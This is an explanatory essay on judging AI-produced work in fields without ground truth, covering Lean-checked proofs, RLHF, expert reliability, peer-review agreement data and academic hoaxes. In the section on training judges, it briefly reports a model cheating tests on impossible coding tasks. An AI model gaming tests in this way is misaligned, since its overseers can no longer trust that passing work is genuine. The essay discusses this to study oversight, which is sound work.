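# Overseeing AI work in fields where profundity and nonsense look alike

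## What makes some AI work hard to check?

When an AI system produces a computer program, a mathematical proof, a business plan or an essay on free will, a *judge* has to decide whether it is any good. The judge may be a journal referee, a paid rater, an ordinary user or a second AI model. Judging is easy when there is *ground truth*, an answer known to be right independently of the judge's opinion, such as the answer key a teacher uses to mark sums. There is no answer key for an essay on free will, so its judge must rely on the text and their own understanding of the subject.

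Bad work in these fields often doesn't look bad. An essay can have the vocabulary, references and assured tone of serious thought without containing any, and a reader who finds it hard to follow cannot easily tell whether the ideas are difficult or missing. Editors and teachers have always had this problem. Language models now produce fluent text on any topic at very little cost, which makes it a practical problem for anyone who trains these models or plans to rely on what they write.

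### Proof, experiment and outcome

The main checks on intellectual work that do not run through somebody's opinion of it are formal proof, experiment and observed outcome.

A formal proof is written in a language so strict that a computer program can check every step against the rules of logic. Most mathematicians instead write proofs in prose, skip the steps that a colleague can fill in, and rely on referees. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes verifying such proofs as extremely labour-intensive. No mathematician can personally verify every result, a difficulty that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". The programming language Lean, which dates from 2013, removes part of the bottleneck because a computer can check a proof once someone has rewritten it as Lean code.

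Experiments do the same for claims about the physical world, though sometimes late. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposedly needed to carry light waves, without good evidence. It took Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 to make physicists drop the idea. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the case to show that capable people can badly misjudge a theory.

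Engineers and cooks check their work by observing the outcome, such as how a prototype drives or how a soup tastes. This works best where trials are cheap and failures do little harm. For example, a developer of speech-recognition software can find most of its faults by testing it on a few hundred recordings, long before anyone depends on it.

Philosophy has almost nothing of the kind. Philosophers constantly use logic to show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but their disputes are mostly over the premises, and no laboratory result would settle whether consequences alone make an action right. Strategy does have outcomes, but they come years later and depend partly on luck. A company that enters a new market and prospers may have had a good plan or good fortune, and nobody can see how the rejected plan would have done. Theoretical work in the sciences can be checked only in part.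 A referee can check the algebra in a physics paper, but testing its claim about nature may require an experiment that nobody can yet perform. Even where experiments are possible, they may correct few errors. Bowkis and colleagues give psychology as an example of a field where hypotheses are hard to verify with confidence, so later research weeds out errors less effectively than it does in physics.

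The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research along similar lines in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). In what he calls "number-go-up" work, the judge only checks whether some measurement improved. In normal science, which for him includes mathematics, the judge can rely on experiments and well-established methods. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people have to rely on "just thinking about it", and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of consensus and clear progress there much weaker.

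### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Recent AI mathematics shows that an outside check can do a lot but still leaves much to a reader. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on fewer than one in ten. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took computing power equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Human referees read research papers far more slowly than that.

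OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would turn up. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low number, but it reflects only the errors people had found by the following day.

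About 45% of the papers OpenAI released came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's earlier warning about the papers without Lean code, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

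When a proof passes Lean's check, a person must still confirm that the statement Lean checked is the theorem in the paper. Xena gives an example of a few lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. This is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That error would be noticed, since Lean should not accept a proof of a false statement. A true statement that falls short of the advertised theorem is more troublesome. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One manuscript, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper.

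An expert can usually compare the two statements quickly, but sometimes it is a large job. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed just to understand the statement fill about 5,600 lines. Xena reported that no one encountered so far had claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases in the list. Still, Lean has reduced what people must judge from a whole proof to a statement and its definitions, on which experts can be expected to agree, and philosophers have no comparable way to reduce what they must judge.

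### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Jan Leike, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in 2024, and Bowkis and colleagues build on the distinction in an argument about AI safety research. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem, is one where people can verify success and experts reliably agree. A *fuzzy task* lacks clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

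A fuzzy task is one where it is hard to specify exactly what makes an answer correct. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, because people do them very well, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues use the term *hard-to-supervise task* for a fuzzy task on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. One of their examples is steering a body of research, which means deciding which directions are worth pursuing and how much to spend on each, much like strategy in business or war. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Anthropic's model Claude already writes almost all of the research code, but he names research taste as a fuzzy task that might delay automating the rest of the research.

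The word "systematically" matters in that definition because a larger panel of judges would average away most random errors. Adding judges does not remove errors they share, such as the belief in the aether that physicists held for decades.

A *conceptual question* is different, though the two overlap. The term comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which applies it to questions that have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving them, but on which people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. One example is whether humans have free will. Whether a certain chemical can cause cancer is not a conceptual question, however long it takes to find out, because scientists broadly agree on what sort of study would show it. Many subjects contain both kinds. In the theory of voting,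 whether a set of axioms contradicts itself is a mathematical question, while what properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual one.

The aether was hard to judge, but it was not a conceptual question, because an answer existed and an experiment eventually bore on it. Perhaps no experiment will ever bear on free will. Conceptual questions differ from matters of taste because arguments about them can make progress, though a sceptic might doubt that any question meets this requirement. Cooper and colleagues concede that few high-level debates in philosophy have ever been settled. They reply that both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and that philosophy textbooks therefore teach arguments more than conclusions. This is a kind of agreement among judges, but nothing outside them confirms it.

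### How judges enter training

The people who judge AI work also shape the models that produce it. Once a language model has learned to continue text, its developers improve it by reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks a program can supply the score, by running the model's code against a set of tests or comparing its final number with the known solution. Developers call such scores verifiable rewards, and Cooper and colleagues note how fast models have progressed on tasks that allow them, such as coding and mathematics. For an essay or a piece of advice there is usually no such program, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*. In its usual form, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer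 they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the score. This score measures approval, so training makes whatever raters prefer more common, including any polished mistakes they approve of. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the errors left after such training will resemble the ones that people fail to spot.

Verifiable rewards can also fail, because a model can sometimes pass the test without doing the task. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, according to company figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues. But a developer who discovers the trick can write a better test, whereas it is harder to correct the judgment of a rater who cannot tell a good argument from a bad one.

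*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise work they could not assess unaided, for instance by splitting a task into easier pieces or by having two models argue before the judge. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far such methods can go, and finds it hard to see them helping average online crowd workers evaluate new string theory research.

### What an acceptance is worth

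Suppose a referee accepts 60% of sound papers and 30% of empty ones. The 30% is the referee's *false acceptance rate*, the share of bad work that a judge accepts as good. *Discrimination* is how well a judge tells good work from bad, and the 30-point gap between the two acceptance rates is a rough measure of it. *Leniency* is how readily a judge accepts work of any quality. A second referee who accepts 90% of sound papers and 60% of empty ones has the same gap but is more lenient. A third who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but no discrimination, so a low false acceptance rate alone doesn't show that a judge is skilled.

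These figures aren't enough to determine how far to trust a paper that the referee has accepted, because that also depends on the share of submissions that are empty. If 20 of 100 submissions are empty, the original referee accepts 48 of the 80 sound papers and 6 of the 20 empty ones, so 6 of the 54 accepted papers, or 11%, are empty. If 80 of the 100 are empty, the same referee, accepting each kind at the same rates, accepts 12 of the 20 sound papers and 24 of the 80 empty ones, so 24 of the 36 accepted papers, or 67%, are empty.

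| Referee accepts | Empty papers among 100 submissions | Sound papers accepted | Empty papers accepted | Empty share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of sound, 30% of empty | 20 | 48 | 6 | 11% |
| 60% of sound, 30% of empty | 80 | 12 | 24 | 67% |
| 90% of sound, 60% of empty | 20 | 72 | 12 | 14% |
| 90% of sound, 60% of empty | 80 | 18 | 48 | 73% |

The rule behind the table is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted paper is empty equal the odds that a submitted paper is empty, multiplied by the false acceptance rate and divided by the acceptance rate for sound papers. For the original referee the multiplier is 30/60, so a favourable verdict halves the odds, whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 8, and odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1.

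AI can raise both the share of submissions that are empty and the rate at which referees accept them. A person may need weeks to write a plausible paper, and that effort has kept some empty work from being submitted. A model can write one in minutes, so the share of empty submissions may rise even if referees read as well as before. Bowkis and colleagues also expect reviewers to miss more mistakes when they are under pressure to get through large quantities of AI-written research, which would raise the false acceptance rate. RLHF could raise it further by making mistakes harder to spot, if the raters in training have the same blind spots as later readers.

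With enough work, a mathematician can measure a referee's false acceptance rate by formalising the papers the referee accepted and rejected, then counting how many of the flawed ones were accepted. In philosophy, separating good papers from empty ones means relying on judges again. An investigator there needs papers known to be empty because of how they were produced, such as ones the investigator wrote to be empty.

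## How reliable is expert judgement when nothing outside it can correct it?

### Choosing between two experts

People who cannot judge a piece of work themselves usually ask an expert, and two experts may give opposite answers. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can have good reason to trust one over the other without first becoming an expert. He defines an expert as someone who, whatever their reputation, holds many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and has the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. Much of what experts say is *esoteric*, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true.

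Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, including the debate between the experts. A novice who cannot assess their premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses also give them. They are even weaker evidence from a language model, which can reply fluently to anything.

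The novice can also count how many other experts take each side, or look at how those experts rate the two rivals, for instance through degrees and licences. The novice can check whether either rival has a motive for bias, too. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The last kind of evidence is each rival's record of past success.

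Counting experts is less useful than it looks. If one referee's approval halves the odds that a paper is empty, a second approval from an equally good referee halves them again only if the two referees' errors are independent. Goldman shows that the value of a second expert Y, who agrees with a first expert X about a claim H, depends on this ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

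A guru's disciple is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence, however many disciples there are. Experts who have never met can also lack independence, because people in one field often learned from the same teachers and books.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Only a specialist can say today whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the specialist was right. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things earns a novice's trust and can then vouch for students and colleagues. Novices have no prospect of checking theories of free will in this way. A philosopher's record consists largely of publications, posts and citations, which all reflect the opinions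 of other philosophers.

### Cognitive islands

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes fields in which only an expert can recognise another expert. A field is a *cognitive island* if outsiders have no test of expertise in it whose results they can judge for themselves, and if no other field that has such a test depends on it. Car repair is not an island, because a driver can see whether the repaired car starts. Particle physics meets only the first condition. Few outsiders can follow it, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and everyone can see that reactors and bombs work. Nguyen's likeliest islands are morality and aesthetics, with philosophy as a possible third.

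Fields can become easier for outsiders to check. Nguyen mentions number theory as a field with no test for outsiders, who cannot tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. The proof assistant Lean now gives them a partial test.

Some philosophers have argued that expert advice is useless in fields where only experts can identify other experts, because anyone able to identify them doesn't need their advice. Nguyen replies that expertise comes in degrees. For example, a philosophy student who repeatedly finds, on reflection, that an adviser's arguments are better than the student's own has good reason to think the adviser is the better philosopher.

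This only works if the student's judgement is roughly sound to begin with. Someone whose judgement is badly wrong will admire advisers with the same faults, and those advisers will confirm the mistakes. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber* and stresses that it can form even when nobody is lazy or acting in bad faith. The same could happen to a whole discipline, because its current members choose the new ones. An island also can't have an agreed licence for experts, because people who start from different views will choose different experts.

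### When intuition deserves trust

Philosophers' arguments about experts don't settle how good the experts' judgement is. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed two conditions under which professional intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had long documented errors of judgement and Klein had long studied skilled firefighters and nurses, so they expected to disagree more than they did.

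Their first condition is a regular environment, with cues reliably connected to what the judge is assessing. The second is adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the infant's blood test came back positive, and researchers later worked out which signs they were using. People who pick individual stocks fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have moved it.

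Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence cannot substitute for the two conditions. People tend to feel confident when their evidence is consistent, and weak evidence that repeats itself is very consistent. Feedback can mislead too. One early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. The predictions came true because the physician was spreading the disease.

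Kahneman and Klein add that most professionals have real skill in some of their tasks and little in others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Philosophy probably divides in the same way. When a philosopher presents an invalid argument, a colleague soon offers a counterexample, so philosophers get plenty of practice at spotting bad inferences. But their only feedback on whether a premise is true is how other philosophers receive it. A philosopher's sense that an argument is invalid therefore deserves more trust than the same philosopher's sense that a theory is correct. The same goes for theoretical physicists, who get far better feedback on their algebra than on their choice among untestable theories.

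Business strategy is an intermediate case. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Strategic decisions*, Klein conceded that the environment for decisions such as entering a market or buying a company is not highly regular, but he thought it had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was warier, particularly about problems that are nearly unique. He also pointed out that some leaders owe their reputations to reckless gambles that happened to succeed, which is misleading feedback because it makes poor judgement look sound.

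### Political forecasters and moral philosophers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested strategic judgement by recording experts' forecasts and later checking them against events. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers roughly 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts, collected over about two decades. In Kahneman and Klein's summary, the highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting. They blame the task more than the experts. The twentieth century would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and nobody could have forecast that.

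The finding does not extend to all forecasting. In Tetlock's later tournaments, where most questions were settled within about a year and forecasters regularly saw their scores, some people stayed well ahead of the rest. These tournaments came closer to meeting both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Someone reading a ten-year plan, whether a consultant or an AI wrote it, is in the position of Tetlock's original experts. Experience may help this reader notice a missing cost or competitor, but not judge whether the plan will work.

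No later event shows whether a philosophical verdict was right, so researchers have instead tested whether irrelevant factors change it. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral puzzles in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. In one well-known pair, a runaway rail vehicle will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or, in the other version, pushes a man into its path. The order of the cases doesn't change the actions being judged, but it shifted people's verdicts, and by about as much among philosophers as in the other groups. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

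In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had some participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case before they answered. The extra reflection did not reduce the effects of order and wording, and philosophers who claimed expertise on these specific puzzles were as susceptible as anyone else. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues more generally that experts are subject to much the same biases as novices.

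These experiments reveal error without ground truth, because a verdict that depends on the order of the questions cannot reliably reflect the facts of the case. But the task differs considerably from refereeing, since participants rated short, deliberately difficult cases, whereas a referee reads a long argument and can look for its weakest step.

### How often reviewers agree

Referees are the experts whom academic fields actually rely on. Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel (2010) pooled 48 studies of journal reviewing, covering 19,443 manuscripts, to find out how far referees of the same manuscript agree. They used a measure called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

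kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement between referees averaged 0.17 across the studies, on a scale where 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means they always agree.

An editor can overrule a single referee, so the consistency of final decisions matters more than the consistency of individual referees. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has measured it twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second, from 2021, in which the committees did not know that a second committee had the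 same paper.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by one committee only | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.35 |

In both years, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. The committees agreed more about which papers to reject. In 2021, only 14.9% of the papers that one committee rejected would have been accepted by the other. They agreed least about which papers were best. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentation at the conference and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

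Other data also show reviewers disagreeing. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used the public reviews of 36,113 papers at another machine-learning conference, ICLR, and estimated that two committees would disagree 20–25% of the time, with no robust trend between 2017 and 2025. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares how different reviewers ranked pairs of papers at 46 conferences. The reviewers agreed on which paper was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

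To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, the shared quality and the individual opinions each accounted for half of the variation. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part "objective", but the model does not separate shared insights from shared mistakes. If needless mathematics impressed every reviewer, it would raise a paper's "objective" score.

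Reviewers can be consistent and still be wrong. Two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and judge badly. This matters for proposals to have AI models review papers. *APRES* (2026) describes an experiment in which committees of language models were often more consistent than human ones. But part of the experiment ran the same model twice, and a model's agreement with itself is little evidence that it is right, because the two judgements aren't independent.

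Seven years later, as a partial check on correctness, Cortes and Lawrence counted how often other researchers had cited each paper. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers, and a weak correlation of 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The evidence that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers is thin. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and one rejected paper has more of them than all but two of the accepted papers. The conclusion about good papers may be too harsh, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to hide a correlation.

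### What disagreement proves

If experts on a yes-or-no question split 60 to 40, at least 40% of them are wrong. Disagreement limits how reliable experts can be on the question that divides them, and in philosophy the limit is low. In 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 931 philosophers at leading departments for the first PhilPapers survey. On free will, 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. About 14% favoured libertarianism, the view that free will exists and is incompatible with such determination, and 12% thought there was no free will. In ethics, 26% favoured theories based on duties, 24% consequences and 18% virtues. If one of those three approaches is correct, roughly three-quarters of those surveyed did not favour it.

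The surveys asked mostly about famous controversies, so they exaggerate how much philosophers disagree overall. Even so, 82% agreed that the external world exists and that people can know about it. The limit also applies only to conclusions. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether people have free will, from secondary questions about the relevant arguments and evidence. People who disagree about the primary questions may all be experts on the secondary ones. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published short counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock, for instance, has a justified true belief but does not seem to know the time. Most specialists accepted that the theory had failed, but they have never agreed on a replacement. Researchers can directly measure how far experts agree when they grade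 individual arguments.

The comparable hope for referees is that they disagree about middling papers but reliably reject terrible ones. The NeurIPS figures fit that hope and a worse possibility equally well. In the hopeful case, 46 of every 100 submissions are respectable, each committee in effect tosses a coin for each of them, and both committees always reject the other 54. In the worse case, 21 submissions are good and 79 are poor, and each committee accepts 70% of the good ones and 10% of the poor ones.

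| Per 100 submissions | Accepted by each committee | Split decisions | Poor papers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses over 46 respectable papers, 54 poor papers always rejected | 23 | 23 | none |
| 70% of 21 good papers accepted, 10% of 79 poor papers accepted | 23 | 23 | about 8 (35%) |

If AI multiplied the number of poor submissions by ten and the committees' habits stayed the same, the committees in the first row would still accept no poor papers, while those in the second would accept 79, alongside about 15 good ones.

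Some evidence is reassuring. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the organisers responsible for the split decisions what had happened, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. But some splits arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what it considered a fatal flaw. That is a small share of the 203 split decisions, but it leaves out any flaw that both committees missed. To find out how often that happens, someone has to submit papers already known to be bad, as hoaxers have done.

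## What do hoaxes on academic journals show?

A hoaxer writes a paper that is meant to be worthless and submits it to a journal as genuine. If the journal accepts it, the mistake looks obvious, and nobody needs another expert's opinion to see it.

### Parodies of theory

In 1996, the physicist Alan Sokal published a hoax article in *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies. The article claimed that quantum gravity, a speculative theory of space and time at the smallest scales, supports progressive politics. One passage connected equality in feminist politics with an axiom of set theory that states only that two sets with the same members are the same set. The article's citations were all real. Sokal wrote in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that any undergraduate in physics or mathematics should have spotted the joke. He wanted to know whether the editors would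 print nonsense that sounded good and flattered their politics, and he admitted that the experiment had no controls.

The editorial collective of *Social Text* voted on submissions without peer review, so no outside referee saw the article. Bruce Robbins, then co-editor, recalls in *Belittled Magazine* that it got only four readings, all positive. The other co-editor, Andrew Ross, wrote soon after the hoax that the collective had accepted the article with a good deal of hesitation, as the work of a progressive physicist new to the field. According to the sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz (2020), the editors had asked for changes, but Sokal refused to make them.

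So the editors may not have thought the article was good. Steven Fuller, a sociologist with an article in the same issue, also missed the parody. In a letter printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), he recalled taking Sokal for a sincere physicist who had read too much cultural studies and too little history of physics. So a reader can miss a parody and still see that a paper is weak. The acceptance is better evidence that the editors were lenient than that they could not tell good work from bad. Sokal later wrote that it showed only that the editors of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty.

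The philosophers Philippe Huneman and Anouk Barberousse hoaxed *Badiou Studies*, a peer-reviewed journal devoted to the French philosopher Alain Badiou, who treats set theory as the most basic account of what exists. Under the name Benedetta Tripodi, they submitted an article on gender in Badiou's mathematical vocabulary. Retraction Watch's *Philosophy journal spoofed, retracts hoax article* (2016) quotes a journal spokesperson confirming that the article passed peer review before publication. The journal retracted it, and the spokesperson blamed the experimental nature of the issue and the pressures on small open-access publishers.

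Huneman and Barberousse argue that words in this kind of writing work as "tags" that remind the reader of phrases in Badiou without expressing a definite thought. A reader who recognises the phrases can then feel that the text makes sense. This plausibly explains how specialists might miss an empty paper. But the hoaxers consider the whole style illegitimate, so an admirer of Badiou could reply that they are poor judges of whether a text written in it is empty.

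### Twenty papers in "grievance studies"

Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian ran a much larger test in 2017 and 2018. They wrote twenty papers for journals in gender studies and neighbouring fields, which they call "grievance studies" because they think scholars there put politics before truth. They started each paper from a conclusion they considered absurd or unethical, then looked for real publications to support it. They aimed at well-ranked journals and paid no publication fees.

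In the summer of 2018, readers on social media ridiculed one of the published papers, and journalists could find no trace of its supposed author. The three hoaxers stopped early and described the project in *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018). By then, journals had accepted seven papers, seven more were under review or waiting to be resubmitted, and the hoaxers had given up on six.

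| Subject of the paper | Outcome by October 2018 |
|---|---|
| "Rape culture" among dogs in parks | Accepted, *Gender, Place and Culture* |
| Bodybuilding for fat bodies | Accepted, *Fat Studies* |
| Straight men, sex toys and transphobia | Accepted, *Sexuality and Culture* |
| Why men visit Hooters restaurants | Accepted, *Sex Roles* |
| Why hoaxes on social justice scholarship are unethical | Accepted, *Hypatia* |
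| Poetic monologue on feminist spirituality | Accepted, *Journal of Poetry Therapy* |
| Feminist solidarity, adapted from *Mein Kampf* | Accepted, *Affilia* |
| Pornography and attitudes to women | Revise and resubmit, *Porn Studies* |
| Feminist artificial intelligence | Revise and resubmit, journal not named |
| Astrology as part of astronomy | Revise and resubmit, *Women's Studies International Forum* |
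| Ranking students by privilege | Reject and resubmit three times, *Hypatia* |
| Language about transgender people at work | Rejected by *Gender & Society*, under review elsewhere |
| Private sexual fantasy as violence | Rejected after review, *Sociological Theory* |
| Memoir on whiteness, adapted from *Mein Kampf* | Rejected after review, *Sociology of Race and Ethnicity* |
| Sexism in women's bodybuilding | Rejected after review, *Sociology of Sport Journal* |
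| Masculinity in Brazilian jiu-jitsu | Rejected after review, *International Review for the Sociology of Sport* |
| Plato's cave as queer theory | Rejected without review, *GLQ* |
| First paper on the ethics of hoaxes | Rejected without review, *Journal of Gender Studies* |
| Defence of autoethnography (research on oneself) | Rejected without review by two journals |
| Masculinity, adapted from *Mein Kampf* | Rejected without review, *Signs* |

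These are the hoaxers' own descriptions, and critics dispute some of them. The hoaxers reported that one journal had invited them to revise a paper, but its editors told the sociologist Alison Phipps that they had rejected it without review. In *What the 'grievance studies' hoax is really about*, Phipps (2018) also objects that the hoaxers called *Hypatia* "warm" towards a paper that it had turned down three times with very critical comments. In *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, the psychologist Geoff Cole argues that the hoaxers never got passages of Hitler's book accepted simply by swapping words, and that the accepted papers were less absurd than the publicity suggested.

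The early failures are as informative as the acceptances. The authors began with crude hoaxes, and by November 2017 they concluded that respected journals would not publish them. They then read more of the literature and followed the reviewers' advice. The share of their papers that editors sent out for review rose from zero to 94%.

Lagerspetz used the correspondence that the authors posted online to count 19 manuscripts, 28 submissions and 21 final decisions. Seven of the decisions were acceptances, so two-thirds of the attempts that reached a decision failed. Lindsay has mentioned 48 submissions, which would make the success rate lower still. Six acceptances followed peer review, but the poetic monologue was accepted without it. The accepting journals had an average impact factor of 0.89, against 1.58 for those that refused. Impact factor measures how often other articles cite a journal's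 recent ones.

The reviewers wrote 37 reports, averaging more than a thousand words, and suggested 97 further publications for the authors to use. One manuscript went through six reviews before the journal accepted it. Lagerspetz concludes that the project ended up testing whether three outsiders could learn, with the reviewers' help, to write a credible paper in a neighbouring field.

Some of those reviewers saw real faults. The pornography paper reported statistics on four men who had supposedly watched 2,328 hours of it. A reviewer pointed out that running statistics on four people makes no sense and told the authors to cut the numbers, but still hoped to see the paper published.

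### Hoaxes in technical fields

Technical subjects have had their own hoaxes, mostly at venues that barely review what they accept. In 2005 three graduate students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that generates computer-science papers by filling sentence patterns with random technical terms and adding graphs and references. They submitted two of its papers to the WMSCI conference, where the organisers rejected one and accepted the other without review.

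Other people then used SCIgen to generate papers without announcing a hoax. The computer scientist Cyril Labbé wrote software that recognises the program's characteristic vocabulary and found more than 120 such papers in conference proceedings from the major publishers Springer and IEEE, which removed them in 2014. Anyone who knew the subject would have seen that the papers were gibberish after reading a page, so the most likely explanation is that no such person read them before publication.

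The journalist John Bohannon ran a broader test for the magazine *Science* in 2013, sending versions of one fake study to 304 open-access journals that charge authors a fee. Each version described a chemical from a lichen that supposedly slowed the growth of cancer cells. The text claimed that larger doses had larger effects, but the graph showed the same effect at every dose. The experiment also lacked a proper comparison, because only the treated cells had received radiation. Of the journals that reached a decision, 157 (62%) accepted the paper and 98 rejected it. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments on any scientific fault, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

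Bohannon's test is the strongest of the hoaxes in two respects. It covered hundreds of journals, and any competent biologist could see the paper's faults, whatever their theoretical sympathies. But he tested fee-charging journals, which earn money by accepting papers, and drew part of the sample from a list of publishers already suspected of having no standards. He included no subscription journals, so the test cannot show whether open-access journals are worse.

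### The Bogdanov affair

Physics had a more troubling case, because its authors insisted they were serious. John Baez's *The Bogdanoff Affair* (2010) recounts how, in October 2002, physicists began to hear that two brothers had published at least five meaningless papers in physics journals as a hoax and had earned doctorates with them. The twins, Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, presented science programmes on French television. They denied any hoax, and The Register's *Bogdanov brothers deny bogosity* (2002) printed their denial with correspondence about the acceptance of one paper by the journal *Classical and Quantum Gravity*.

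One of the papers stated that the plane in which a Foucault pendulum swings always lines up with the initial singularity, the point from which the universe is supposed to have begun. Baez, a mathematical physicist, questioned the brothers online and worked out what this could mean. Because the big bang happened everywhere, any plane can be said to meet it, so the claim means only that a plane contains a point.

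Baez also posted some of the referees' reports. According to Baez's earlier page, *The Bogdanov Affair* (2004), two of them mostly summarised the paper and corrected its spelling and style, though the one for *Classical and Quantum Gravity* also asked for many clarifications. Eli Hawkins refereed a paper called "The KMS state of spacetime at the Planck scale" for another journal and recommended rejection, reporting that almost nothing in one section was right. A third journal had already published a paper with that title, after its referee called the viewpoint potentially interesting.

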